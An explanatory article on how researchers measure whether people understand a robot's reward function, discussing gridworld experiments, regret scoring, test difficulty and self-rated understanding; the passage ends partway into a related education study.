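# Measuring Whether a Person Has Understood a Robot's Objective

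## What there is to understand: a robot's reward function and how people are taught it

A reward function is a rule that gives a robot points or penalties for what happens while it acts. Engineers write the rule, or have software learn it from data, to specify what the robot should achieve, and the robot's planning software looks for the behaviour that earns the most points. People who ride in the robot, work next to it or certify it as safe rarely see the rule, so they have to judge from the robot's behaviour what it will do next. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car's objective puts safety far above speed will expect the braking, while a newcomer may be frightened.

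People get used to a robot if they watch it for long enough. Researchers have tried to shorten the process by teaching people the reward function, usually through selected examples of the robot's behaviour. Whether the teaching appears to have worked depends a good deal on how they measure it. Much of the direct evidence comes from Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University, whose work on the question began in 2021 and continued through Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025), *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*. In the group's main experiments, the participants came from an online recruitment site and the robots moved around on-screen grids of 10 to 25 squares. The results therefore describe how people learn a simple game and may not apply to cars or warehouse robots.

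### The delivery robot

The group's usual example, which Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, sets out at length, is a robot that carries a package across a grid to a destination. Some squares hold mud, and there may be a charging station. Each mud patch that the robot crosses costs 3 points, recharging the battery earns 3.5 points, and every step costs 1 point. The things that the rule counts (mud patches, recharges, steps) are its reward features. The points attached to them (-3, +3.5 and -1) are the reward weights. In symbols,

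R = w · φ = (w_mud × φ_mud) + (w_recharge × φ_recharge) + (w_step × φ_step)

where φ is the list of feature counts and w the list of weights. In words: count how often each thing happens, multiply each count by its weight, and add up the results. Suppose that the straight route to the destination takes six steps and crosses one mud patch, and that a detour of two extra steps avoids the mud. The straight route scores -6 - 3 = -9 and the detour scores -8, so the robot takes the detour. If going round took four extra steps, the detour would score -10 and the robot would drive through the mud. (The full mathematics also includes a discount factor, which can make later points count for less. It is left out here.)

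Only the proportions between the weights affect behaviour. Doubling all three would double every score without changing which route is best. Lee therefore rescales the weights so that their squares add up to one, which turns -3, 3.5 and -1 into roughly -0.64, 0.74 and -0.21.

A policy is the rule that fixes what the robot does in each situation. The best policy changes from one grid to the next, because the mud and the charging station lie in different places, but the weights stay the same. Lee calls a family of such grids a domain. Formally, each grid is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a starting point, a discount factor and a reward function. The grids in one domain share their actions, discount factor and reward function and may differ in everything else. People are taught the reward function, rather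 than a single policy that covers only one grid, because someone who has grasped the weights can in principle work out the robot's route on a grid they have never seen.

The experiments also use a harder domain, in which the robot can pick up a skateboard on its way to a goal. The robot again loses 1 point per step, but it regains 0.825 for a step on the skateboard and 0.4875 for a step along a marked path. It therefore loses only 0.175 points per step when riding. If the goal is six steps away and the skateboard is two steps away in the opposite direction, the robot loses 6 points by walking to the goal, but only 2 + (8 × 0.175) = 3.4 by fetching the skateboard and riding there, ignoring any penalty for picking it up. If the goal is only two steps away, the robot loses 2 points by walking and 2.7 by fetching the skateboard. Both domains have three features, but the second is clearly harder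 for people. Lee's explanation is that mud requires a local decision about one obstacle, whereas the skateboard requires comparing whole routes that may differ by a fraction of a point.

### Working back from a path to the weights

In a demonstration, the experimenters show a person the robot's best route on one grid. They give no numbers, so the person has to infer the weights from the fact that this route was the best one available. Computer scientists call the automated version of this reasoning inverse reinforcement learning, and they developed it so that machines could infer people's objectives from behaviour. Huang and colleagues swapped the roles, so the robot acts and the person infers its objective.

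The two-step detour shows how the inference goes. The robot took eight steps and crossed no mud, when it could have taken six steps and crossed one patch. Since the chosen route must score at least as well as the rejected one,

8 × w_step ≥ (6 × w_step) + w_mud, and so w_mud ≤ 2 × w_step.

Steps carry a negative weight, so the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. To infer this, the learner must already believe that steps are penalized, and the researchers assume that people expect a robot to prefer short routes. A second demonstration gives an upper limit. Two mud patches block the way, going around them would take four extra steps, and the robot drives straight through. The penalty for mud must therefore be no larger than that for four steps. The true figure is three, but the learner cannot narrow the range further from these two demonstrations. The learner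 also cannot infer anything about recharging, because neither grid has a charging station.

Lee calls the set of all weights that would make a given behaviour optimal its behaviour equivalence class, and treats a demonstration as more informative the smaller this set is. People whose beliefs fall within the same set will make the same prediction. For example, every detour on a square grid adds an even number of steps, so two learners who think crossing mud is as bad as 2.5 and 3.5 extra steps respectively will draw the same route whenever the choice is between crossing one patch and going round it. A correct prediction is therefore evidence that a person's weights lie in the right region, but it can't show that the person has the right numbers.

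People may not learn from demonstrations the way inverse reinforcement learning assumes. The inference above depends on comparing the route taken with the route through the mud, but a person may have a different alternative in mind, or none. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore hold that a demonstration is informative when it differs strongly from what the learner expected the robot to do. People may also be less exact than an ideal learner, who rules out every set of weights under which the observed route would be even slightly worse than the best one. Huang and colleagues doubted that people can tell a perfect route from a nearly perfect one, and tested several models of a less exact learner in a driving simulation. Examples chosen for one of these models helped people anticipate the car's behavior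 better than examples chosen for the ideal learner did. Examples chosen for the other inexact models worked about as well as those chosen for the ideal learner.

Lee's first experiment supports the same conclusion. He gave 54 people demonstrations that carried low, medium or maximum information for an ideal learner. If people learned as the algorithm does, the maximum-information group should have predicted best. That group found the best route in 61% of tests, compared with 65% for the medium group and 67% for the low group. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Participants also tended to rate the most informative demonstrations as the least informative.

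Participants' comments in this experiment and its companion give some indication of how they reasoned. Two coders sorted 47 comments. They classed 25 and 27 respectively as resembling inverse reinforcement learning, and 7 and 9 as imitation, in which a person copies patterns of movement without considering what the movements are worth. They found the rest unclear. One participant wrote out five inequalities with letters for the unknown weights, assumed that each step took away 1 point and solved for the others. Another described memorising the pattern of each level. Inverse reinforcement learning seems a fair first approximation of how people learn a reward function, though the coders agreed on only 79% of the comments, and the instructions had told everyone that the score depended on certain features, which encourages people to look for weights.

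### How an experiment runs

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, follow an order that most of the group's experiments share.

1. **Tutorial.** Participants learn how the game works and which features affect the score. In the earliest experiments they also practised the keyboard controls on a trial grid with a running score.
2. **Teaching.** They watch demonstrations in one domain. Depending on the experiment and the group, they may also take practice tests, see corrections and receive further demonstrations after a mistake. After each demonstration or test they rate whether it improved their understanding.
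3. **Ratings.** When the teaching ends, they rate their attention, the usability of the teaching and their understanding.
4. **Prediction tests.** They draw the route that they expect the robot to take on six new grids, two easy, two of medium difficulty and two hard, in random order.

They then repeat the teaching, ratings and tests in the other domain. So people rate their understanding before the final tests can expose any gaps in it.

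A test grid is hard when few of the weights that a learner might plausibly believe in would lead to the correct route. In an experiment, Lee analyzed results from 212 people and found that they drew the best route in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. The choice of grids therefore strongly affects how well people seem to have understood the reward function.

Participants see abstract shapes instead of realistic pictures. Mud, for instance, is a yellow square, and the skateboard is an orange rectangle. With realistic pictures, people would guess from everyday knowledge that mud is bad for a delivery robot and a battery is good, and they could predict some routes correctly without learning anything from the demonstrations. Owners of real robots could use that knowledge, though, so the scores are probably a better measure of the teaching than of how well people would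 understand a delivery robot on their own street.

The experimenters tell participants what the features are, but not their weights. A participant knows that entering a yellow square affects the score, and has to work out from the demonstrations whether it helps or hurts and by how much. This matches the mathematics, which treats the features as known and the weights as unknown, and it keeps the task manageable. If participants weren't told the features, a wrong prediction could mean either that they had misjudged a weight or that they hadn't noticed the feature counted. These experiments therefore don't test whether people can discover what a robot's objective includes. Huang and colleagues also assumed that people know the features, and left that question for later work.

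Some confusion remained despite these precautions. Early versions of the game let the robot quit when finishing the task would lower its total reward, and people found this very hard to predict. Lee suspects that they assumed the robot would finish and thought only about how it would do so. He removed the option from later experiments.

### Four meanings of "understanding the objective"

A person who has gone through this procedure might have learned any of four things, and different measures aim at each.

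| Meaning | In the delivery domain | Measures aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the weights | Mud costs three steps; a recharge is worth three and a half | Asking people to state the weights, or to pick out the relevant features and weight them |
| Predicting behaviour | Drawing the robot's route on a new grid | Prediction tests, scored by regret (the points lost compared with the best route) or as right or wrong; choosing the best of several routes |
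| Explaining behaviour | "It went round because two steps cost less than the mud" | Open questions that people answer in their own words |
| Feeling that one understands | Being confident of having grasped the strategy | Understanding and improvement ratings |

Knowing the weights is different from knowing the behaviour they produce, even though the weights determine the behaviour. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) separate measures of whether people know the features and weights from measures of whether they know the resulting behaviour. They warn that people who know every weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan, which on the skateboard grid requires adding up fractions along several routes. Conversely, a person who has learned to go round one yellow square but through a wall of them may predict the behaviour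 well without knowing the weights.

Researchers differ on how much it matters if someone can predict a robot's behavior but cannot state the weights in its reward function. Huang and colleagues think it hardly matters, because users need only a rough, unspoken sense of the trade-offs, enough to anticipate the robot in new situations. Lee also tests prediction and does not ask for exact weights, arguing that people reason approximately. Sanneman and Shah consider a user who is trying to teach the robot what to value and must find out where its current reward function is wrong. This user could watch the robot choose a bad route and still not know which weight to correct. Prediction seems the right test for a passenger, but someone who has to correct the reward function has more need to know the weights.

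Explanation gets the least attention in these experiments. Sanneman and Shah propose asking people how they think the robot makes decisions, but they score only the features each answer names and the order of importance it gives them, by comparing these with the true ones. A person could score well without being able to explain any of the robot's detours, so in practice the measure is closer to a test of knowledge of the weights than of explanation.

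A person can feel that they understand a robot's reward function without having any correct beliefs about it, and the only way to find out whether they feel this is to ask them. The questionnaires on attention and usability instead measure how absorbing and how tiring the teaching was. A participant can enjoy the lesson and still send the robot through the wrong yellow square.

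## Regret: scoring a person's prediction of what the robot will do

Researchers can score each route that a participant draws in the prediction tests by its regret, the number of points that the robot would lose by following that route instead of its own best one:

regret = R(best route) − R(participant's route)

The researchers use the robot's true weights to calculate the rewards for the participant's route and the best route. The participant's own idea of the weights affects the score only through the route they draw. A regret of zero means that their route is as good as the best one, even if the two routes differ, and a larger regret means a worse route.

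### Opposite mistakes, same score

With the delivery weights scaled to unit length, each step lowers the reward by about 0.21, each mud patch lowers it by 0.64 and a recharge raises it by 0.74. Two hypothetical participants, Ana and Ben, each draw the route they expect the robot to take. On Ana's grid, the straight route takes six steps and crosses one mud patch, and a detour of eight steps avoids the mud. Ana thinks mud hardly matters, so she draws the straight route. Ben's grid is the same except that the detour takes ten steps. Ben thinks mud is disastrous, so he draws the detour.

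| | Robot's best route | Participant's route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Round the mud: 8 steps, −1.70 | Through the mud: 6 steps and one patch, −1.91 | 0.21 |
| Ben | Through the mud: 6 steps and one patch, −1.91 | Round the mud: 10 steps, −2.12 | 0.21 |

Ana underestimates the penalty for mud and Ben overestimates it, but both have a regret equivalent to one step. A teacher who saw only their scores could not tell that Ana and Ben need opposite corrections.

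The drawings are more useful than the scores here. Ana's route suggests that she thinks a patch is no worse than two extra steps, and Ben's suggests that he thinks it is at least as bad as four. In Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the teaching software used this kind of information for participants with the full feedback loop. It compared each wrong route with the best one, identified the trade-off the person had missed, and chose a further demonstration and test on that trade-off. Researchers who report only a group's average regret lose this information.

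Mean regret also doesn't distinguish several small errors from one large one. A participant who wastes one step on each of six grids has a mean regret of 0.21, the same as a participant who draws five perfect routes and wastes six steps on the last grid. The first probably has a slightly wrong idea of the weights, while the second may have understood them well and misread one grid.

### Zero regret with the wrong weights

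The detour takes two extra steps on Ana's grid and four on Ben's, so anyone who believes a mud patch is as bad as *m* steps has zero regret on both grids if *m* is between two and four. A person whose *m* is 2.1 gets the same perfect score as one whose *m* is 3.9.

A researcher could narrow the range with a different grid. If three patches lie in a row, the robot's objective penalizes crossing them as much as nine steps, so the robot would take a detour of eight extra steps but not one of ten. A participant would need an *m* between about 2.7 and 3.3 to predict both choices correctly. But the delivery grid in the 2024 experiment had only ten squares, which leaves little room for detours that long.

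Each of the two original grids is a much weaker test on its own. A participant who thinks crossing mud is as bad as taking a hundred steps will get Ana's grid right. On Ben's grid, the shortest route happens to be the best one, so a participant who has learned nothing and assumes that robots take the shortest route will also get zero regret. Some correct predictions therefore reflect what people believed before the teaching.

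The formula comes from work on software that learns from demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to find the smallest set of demonstrations from which such a program could learn a task. They could not require the program to recover the true weights, because infinitely many reward functions explain any given behaviour equally well. Instead they measured the reward that the program would lose by acting on the weights it had inferred. They called this the policy loss:

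loss = w* · (μ_best − μ_learner)

Here w* is the list of true weights, μ_best is the list of expected feature counts under the best policy, and μ_learner is the corresponding list for the policy the learner would follow. The calculation is the same as for regret, except that it covers a whole policy, while the experiments with people score one drawn route at a time.

Brown and Niekum proved that the loss is zero for any weights that make the best policy optimal, a set called the policy's behaviour equivalence class. They had to exclude reward functions that give the same reward everywhere, since every behaviour is equally good under those. The result suited their purpose, because a program that always acts well has learned the task whatever weights it uses. When the loss is used to measure human comprehension, however, two people with perfect scores might still predict different routes on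 other grids.

### Scoring routes as right or wrong

In his earlier experiments, Lee used a simpler measure, the optimal response. A route counts as correct only if it earns the best possible reward, and the researchers report the percentage of correct routes. Readers can understand this percentage without knowing the weights, and rescaling the weights does not change it.

The drawback of the yes-or-no score is that it counts all mistakes the same. In the skateboard domain, a participant might ignore the skateboard when the goal is six steps away and the skateboard is two steps in the opposite direction. Fetching it would have saved the robot 2.6 points, or about 1.88 after scaling. Another participant might fetch the skateboard when the goal is only two steps away, which wastes 0.7 points, or about 0.51 after scaling. A person who makes this much smaller error may have quite a good idea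 of how far the robot will go for a skateboard.

The number of mistakes and the amount of reward lost to them can change separately. Brown and Niekum tested an older method of choosing demonstrations on 20 random grids of 81 squares each. They recorded the policy loss, which measures the lost reward, and the share of squares on which the learning program chose a wrong action. When the method drew ten million random samples instead of one million, the average loss fell from 1.08 to 0.56, but the share of wrong actions fell only from 19.6% to 18.6%.

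Something similar may have happened with people in the 2024 experiment. Lee first scored the predictions as right or wrong and found no significant differences. He then switched to regret, which he considered a finer measure, and found that people with the full feedback loop had 43% lower regret than people who saw only demonstrations. Perhaps the feedback made people's mistakes smaller without making them much rarer. The yes-or-no scores, with six tests in each domain, may also have been too coarse to detect a real increase in correct answers. Trying two scores raises the chance that one will show a difference by luck, so an effect that appears under only one deserves some caution.

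A yes-or-no score is still convenient during the teaching, when the software has to decide what to do next. The teaching loop in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses one. Learners draw the robot's route on a new grid. If the route is optimal, the software tells them so and lets them move on. If not, it shows them the best route alongside their own.

### Raw and normalised regret

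A mistake on a short route may seem worse than the same mistake on a long one. In Lee's example, the participant needlessly crosses one mud patch on each of two delivery grids, so the regret is 0.64 both times. Normalised regret, which divides the regret by the size of the best route's reward, is 0.60 on one grid and 0.43 on the other. These figures are consistent with best routes of five and seven steps, which score about −1.06 and −1.48.

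Lee chose raw regret because he wanted to measure how much people had learned. A needless mud crossing suggests the same gap in someone's knowledge whether the trip is long or short, so he argues that it should receive the same penalty. He accepts that normalised regret is better for some purposes, because a ten-minute detour hardly matters on a five-hour journey but is a nuisance on a ten-minute daily trip. The choice made little difference in his data, and every significant result held under both versions.

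Sanneman and Shah prefer to normalise. They want to combine the prediction score with three others, all of which run from zero to one with higher values meaning better understanding, so they use

score = 1 − (R(best route) − R(participant's route)) / R(best route)

The formula works when the best route earns a positive total. In the delivery domain the total is usually negative, because every step loses points. Dividing by a negative number reverses the sign, so the needless mud crossing on the five-step route would score 1.60, higher than a perfect prediction. Researchers can avoid this by dividing by the absolute value of the reward, as the 0.60 and 0.43 in Lee's example imply.

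Even with that correction, a small mistake can produce a large normalised regret when the best route's reward is close to zero. Suppose the best route takes four steps and includes one recharge, so it earns 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 in the original points. A participant who crosses one mud patch along the way loses 3 points, so their normalised regret is 6, ten times the figure for the same mistake on Lee's five-step route. On Sanneman and Shah's scale, with the sign corrected, the participant would score −5. One grid like this could outweigh several others in an average. Normalising is safest when the best routes have rewards well away from zero, which researchers can check before they choose the grids.

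### How researchers choose tests and grade their difficulty

A good set of tests should include some grids that a person with a rough idea of the objective will get right and others that require a more precise idea. Lee and his colleagues grade the grids with behaviour equivalence classes. They scale the three weights to unit length, so every possible set of weights is a point on the surface of a sphere. Comparing the robot's route with one alternative cuts the sphere through its centre and rules out the weights on one side of the cut. For example, learning that the robot loses points for each step rules out half of the surface. The region that remains after all the comparisons for a grid is the equivalence class of the robot's route.

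Lee first measured a test's difficulty by the size of this region. A test with a large region should be easy because many beliefs lead to the correct route, while a small region requires a person to have fairly accurate weights. He computed the regions for 25,600 possible demonstrations in the delivery domain, grouped them by size, and took easy, medium and hard tests from different groups. He used a similar procedure for the other domains. Across two experiments with 162 people in total, participants drew the best route in 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

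The size of the region leaves out what the person already believes. A region may be large and still contain few of the weights that a particular learner has in mind. In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues therefore measured how far the two overlapped:

1. They modelled the beliefs of someone who had watched all the demonstrations. They assumed cautiously that this person would know only whether each feature earns or costs points.
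2. For each possible grid, they worked out which weights would produce the robot's route. They compared that route with small variations on it and with the routes that people holding various plausible beliefs would expect.
3. They measured how much of the modelled person's beliefs lay inside this set. The smaller the overlap, the harder the test.
4. They sorted the grids into five groups by overlap and drew the easy, medium and hard tests from the first, third and fifth.

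People again scored lower on the harder tests and were less confident in their answers to them. This supports the difficulty grading on average. But the study used one model of a learner for everybody, so a grid it classed as hard might be easy for a participant whose beliefs happened to be accurate.

A test is hard when values that the learner still considers possible lead to the wrong prediction. Suppose someone has learned from the demonstrations that crossing a mud patch is as bad as taking two to four extra steps, and that a recharge is worth between two and four. Ana's grid is easy for this person, since everything they consider possible leads to the detour. A grid with two routes of equal length is harder if one route crosses a mud patch and reaches a charging station, and the other does neither. The robot takes the first route because it gains 3.5 points from the recharge and loses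 3 in the mud. The learner can predict this only if they know that the recharge outweighs the mud. If they consider every value in the two ranges equally likely, half of the combinations give the wrong answer.

The robot gains only half a point from the better route, or about 0.11 after scaling, so a participant who gets this hard test wrong has half as much regret as Ana. The test is hard because the two routes are almost equally good, which also means that a mistake adds little regret. Not every hard test involves a near-tie, but regret gives near-ties less weight than the yes-or-no score does. Two researchers who use the same grids could therefore disagree about which group understood the robot better if one measures regret and the other uses the yes-or-no score.

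### When the mix of tests decides the result

The 2022 study compared ways of choosing demonstrations. Lee and colleagues called their new method counterfactual scaffolding, after the teaching term for support that lets a learner build up to a difficult task in stages. The software keeps a model of the weights that a learner may believe in. For each possible demonstration, it works out which routes the learner would expect under a sample of those weights. It then shows the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the remaining weights, updates the model and repeats the process. The baseline method also moved towards more informative demonstrations, but it ignored the learner's beliefs. It compared the robot's route only with routes in which the robot takes one different action and then carries on as well as it can.

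Half of the participants in each condition also learned about the features gradually. In the delivery domain, they saw how the robot trades off mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and finally all three together. Each of the 216 participants learned about three domains and took six tests in each. The third domain had two kinds of tile, with a different penalty for crossing each. By the end, every version of the teaching would have given an ideal learner the same information.

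After excluding four people with unusually low scores, the researchers found no significant overall difference between counterfactual scaffolding and the baseline, but the results varied with test difficulty. On easy tests, people who had learned with the baseline method drew the best route 90% of the time, compared with 83% for counterfactual scaffolding. On hard tests, counterfactual scaffolding led by 44% to 37%. The difficulty of the tests therefore determined whether the new method appeared to improve or worsen people's predictions of the robot.

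The scores for the four groups give a more complicated picture.

| Method | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Counterfactual | Together | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Baseline | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Baseline | Together | 91% | 39% | 67% |

The poor result on easy tests comes entirely from the people who learned with the counterfactual method and met all the features together. People who used the same method but met the features gradually did as well on easy tests as any other group. They also scored highest on hard tests, though the differences between the four groups there may be due to chance. So counterfactual scaffolding may damage people's grasp of the basics only when they have to deal with every feature at once.

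The reversal also depends on the domain. When Lee analysed the three domains separately, it was significant only with the skateboard, where the counterfactual method led by 49% to 27% on hard tests and trailed by 59% to 77% on easy ones. Averaged over three domains, these gaps of 22 and 18 points contribute about seven and six points, nearly all of the combined result. The analysis is exploratory because Lee did it after a later experiment had shown large differences between domains.

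Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. Participants who learned with the counterfactual method did rate the teaching as more effortful, and they replayed the demonstrations slightly more often. Lee also notes that the information needed for the easy tests came in the early demonstrations and the information for the hard tests came in the later ones, so people may simply have remembered the later routes better and copied them. Someone who had narrowed down the weights enough to pass the hard tests should also have been able to pass the easy ones.

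### Copying and planning errors

An earlier experiment by Lee, with 108 people, also hints at copying. Some participants saw only highly informative demonstrations, and others saw demonstrations that became more informative step by step. The first group drew the best route in 46% of hard tests and the second in 34%. The first group did slightly worse on easy and medium tests, but the difference was not significant. Lee used the same measure to rank demonstrations and tests, so a highly informative demonstration looks much like a hard test. People may have done best on the tests that resembled what they had watched.

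Researchers try to prevent copying by testing people on grids that did not appear in the teaching. For the practice tests in their 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues chose grids that looked as different as possible from the demonstrations, with extra objects to distract the learner. This makes it hard to reproduce a remembered route. It is less effective against a simple habit, such as going round a single yellow square, because the habit works on any grid where the detour is short. Grids like Ana's and Ben's would reveal such a habit. They look almost the same, but the robot goes round the mud on one and through it on the other, and only someone who compares the penalty for crossing the mud with the length of the detour will get both right.

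A wrong route is also hard to interpret, because even someone who knows the weights may plan badly. On the skateboard grid where the goal is only two steps away, one participant may wrongly believe that the robot earns points by riding. Another may know the exact weights but forget to count the two steps to the skateboard. Both send the robot to fetch the skateboard, and both have a regret of 0.51. The first participant needs to learn more about the objective, while the second needs to plan more carefully.

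Adding more tests, or testing at several levels of difficulty, does not remove this ambiguity. A person who fails mainly on hard grids may have imprecise weights or trouble comparing long routes, and hard grids in the skateboard domain often require both precise weights and long comparisons. Researchers can learn more by giving some participants the weights as numbers before the same tests. These participants' mistakes can't come from not having been told the weights. When Lee tried this, participants still drew suboptimal routes, so at least part of the regret in these domains probably reflects the difficulty of planning.

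### Comparing scores from different domains

In the 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues found a mean regret of 0.18 in the delivery domain and 0.45 in the skateboard domain. These figures can't be compared directly as measures of how bad people's mistakes were, because the researchers scaled each domain's weights to unit length separately. The delivery domain has a large penalty for mud and a large reward for recharging, so scaling shrinks the penalty for a single step to 0.21. The other weights in the skateboard domain are smaller, so the penalty for an ordinary step is still 0.72. A participant who wastes one step on foot in the skateboard domain therefore gets more than three times as much regret as one who wastes a step in the delivery domain.

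Measured in ordinary steps, the average mistake lost reward equal to about 0.85 of a step in the delivery domain and 0.62 in the skateboard domain, which reverses their order. This comparison is not neutral either, because a step on the skateboard carries a much smaller penalty than a step on foot. Normalised regret avoids the scaling problem because a change in scale multiplies the loss and the best route's reward by the same factor. Lee recommends it for comparing domains whose weights and feature counts differ greatly, but did not think it necessary for his own two domains, which had 10 and 24 squares and similar feature counts.

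Other evidence suggests that people find the robot harder to predict in the skateboard domain, though the two average regrets don't measure how much harder. The difference between the domains remained significant when Lee used normalised regret. In the 2022 study, people drew the best route in 59% to 77% of the easy skateboard tests, depending on how they had learned, compared with 83% to 90% of easy tests across all three domains.

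## Asking people whether they understand

A route drawn on a test grid doesn't show whether the person was sure of it or guessing, or whether they believed after the teaching that they understood the robot, so researchers have to ask. Believing they understand the robot may affect how much people rely on their own predictions. The Carnegie Mellon group has used four questions for this, all listed in Lee's thesis, which people answer on a five-point scale.

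| Rating | Question | When people answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Do you feel that you now understand the game strategy?" | Once per domain, after the teaching and before the final tests |
| Improvement | "Did this interaction improve your understanding of the game strategy?" | After every demonstration and every practice test |
| Informativeness | "How informative were these demonstrations in understanding how to score well in this game?" | Once per domain, after the demonstrations and before the tests |
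| Confidence | "How confident are you that you obtained the optimal score?" | After each final test |

The group used the understanding and improvement questions in its 2024 experiment on feedback. The informativeness and confidence questions come from two 2021 studies. "Game strategy" means the robot's policy, because the experiments present the robot's behaviour as a puzzle game.

### What a single answer can capture

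A participant who rates their understanding as four out of five might know roughly what each weight is, or might have picked up a habit, such as going round yellow squares, and feel that this is the strategy. Participants have to decide for themselves what counts as understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar confusion about devices. Someone who wants to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Because the same words cover both kinds of knowledge, people who can operate a device may believe they know how its parts produce its behaviour. Likewise, a participant who feels able to play the game may report that they understand the strategy without having considered how many steps a mud patch is worth.

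Participants answer the understanding question before the final tests, so they are effectively predicting how they will do on grids they haven't seen. This is useful if researchers want to know what a real user would believe when starting work beside the robot after a lesson, before making any mistakes that would correct that belief. But it makes groups harder to compare. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw only demonstrations had not yet had to predict a route in that domain, while people with practice tests might have just watched the software correct several of their routes. A rating of four from someone in the first group may mean only that they haven't yet got a route wrong. Practice tests could therefore improve people's knowledge while lowering their ratings.

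The improvement question produces far more data than the understanding question. The median participant with the full feedback loop went through 11 demonstrations and tests in the delivery domain and 22 in the skateboard domain, which makes about 33 improvement ratings but only two understanding ratings. Averaging so many answers reduces the effect of a careless one. But a quick learner who works out the weights from the first three demonstrations, and truthfully answers that the rest added nothing, will have a lower average than someone who feels slightly less confused each time and may still be confused at the end.

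People also differ in how readily they rate their own understanding a five. Random assignment should roughly balance these habits between groups, but it can't do so between two individuals, so a teacher can't conclude that a person who answers four understands more than one who answers three.

### Confidence falls as the tests get harder

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) reports two online studies with 162 participants in total, divided into nine groups of 18. The first study varied how much information the demonstrations carried, and its 54 participants saw two or three demonstrations per domain. The second varied the order and appearance of the demonstrations, and its 108 participants saw five per domain. Everyone learned about the delivery robot, the skateboard robot and a third robot that could go to either of two goals with different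 rewards. Besides informativeness and confidence, participants rated how much mental effort the demonstrations had taken and how puzzling they were.

Participants were less confident on harder tests. The correlation between difficulty and confidence was −0.40, where −1 would mean that confidence always fell as difficulty rose and 0 would mean no tendency either way. In the group's 2022 study, which used a different measure of difficulty and a slightly different question, the correlation was −0.36. People therefore seem to have some sense of which of their predictions are less likely to be right.

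These correlations relate confidence to the difficulty of the grid, not to whether the person's answer was right. Participants in the 2021 studies got most of the hard tests wrong. If they had typically rated their confidence as five on easy tests and four on hard ones, the correlation could have been just as strong, but they would still have been much too sure of their answers on the hard tests. This is hard to check on a five-point scale, because nobody has defined how often a person who chooses "four" should be right. Researchers could instead ask people for the percentage chance that their route is the best one, and compare those figures with the percentage of routes that were the best.

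### When the most informative demonstrations seem the least informative

In the first 2021 study, participants tended to rate demonstrations as less informative the more information they contained for an ideal learner (a correlation of −0.28). The group whose demonstrations were most informative by that measure also had the lowest test scores, so the ratings conflicted with the algorithm's measure of information but not with the evidence of what people had learned. The scores were too close to prove that participants judged correctly.

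Lee suspects that participants could not digest so much information at once. A person may need a second example of the same trade-off, even though an ideal learner would gain nothing from it. The correlation is also weak and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers tested two other correlations, between the amount of information and ratings of effort and puzzlement, and neither was significant.

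In the second study, some participants saw the demonstrations from least to most informative and others saw the same ones in reverse. The researchers had asked about puzzlement partly because they expected the reversed order to confuse people, but their answers didn't show this, and none of the three ratings differed significantly between the orders. The reversed order didn't hurt people's predictions either. Both groups drew the best route in 89% of easy tests and 69% of medium ones. Lee's explanation is that his measure of information didn't match what people find hard, so neither order really ran from easy to difficult.

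### Clearer pictures and more puzzled people

The second study also varied how the demonstrations looked. Half of the participants saw uncluttered grids, each as similar as possible to the one before. If the robot drove straight to its destination on one grid and took a detour on the next, a single new mud patch might be the only difference between the two grids, which should help people see why the route had changed. The other half saw cluttered grids that differed from one another as much as possible.

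On hard tests, people who had seen the clearer grids drew the best route 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly on easy or medium tests, or overall. About 10 of the 14 points gained on hard tests came from the skateboard domain, one of three averaged together, where the share of best routes rose from 33% to 62%.

Yet the people who had seen the clearer grids rated the demonstrations as more puzzling and effortful than the other half did. The two halves' informativeness ratings did not differ significantly. A researcher who used the puzzlement ratings to pick the least confusing demonstrations would have chosen the grids that prepared people worse for the hard tests.

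Lee attributes this mainly to flaws in the study. Participants couldn't replay earlier demonstrations, and when two consecutive grids looked almost the same, some thought they were identical and that the robot had changed its behaviour for no reason. One person was puzzled that the robot had quit on one grid and then completed the task on what seemed to be the same grid. The questions were also loosely worded. Another participant explained an effort rating by saying it was hard to remember that quitting was allowed, which has little to do with working out the robot's objective.

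Part of the result may have a less discouraging explanation. The clearer grids were supposed to make people notice that a small change in the grid had changed the robot's route, and someone who notices this may well feel puzzled until they work out why. People who saw a series of unrelated grids had less reason to wonder. The study can't distinguish this useful puzzlement from puzzlement caused by forgetting what the last grid looked like.

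For the 2022 study, the researchers let people replay any demonstration and dropped the puzzlement question. They also asked how much effort people needed "to understand the best strategy" rather than to process the demonstrations. Good scores and high effort still went together to some extent. The group with the highest overall score had a median effort rating of three, compared with two in each of the other groups, though its lead in score was small enough to be chance.

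### Why people can learn more and feel that they have learned less

Education researchers have studied the gap between felt and actual learning with many more people and more realistic lessons. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes the clearest experiment. The researchers randomly divided students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two classes. One group had a lecture on fluids and an active class on static equilibrium, in which they tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. The other group had the same two kinds of class with the topics swapped. Both kinds used the same handouts, problems and solutions, so the main difference was whether students attempted the problems first.

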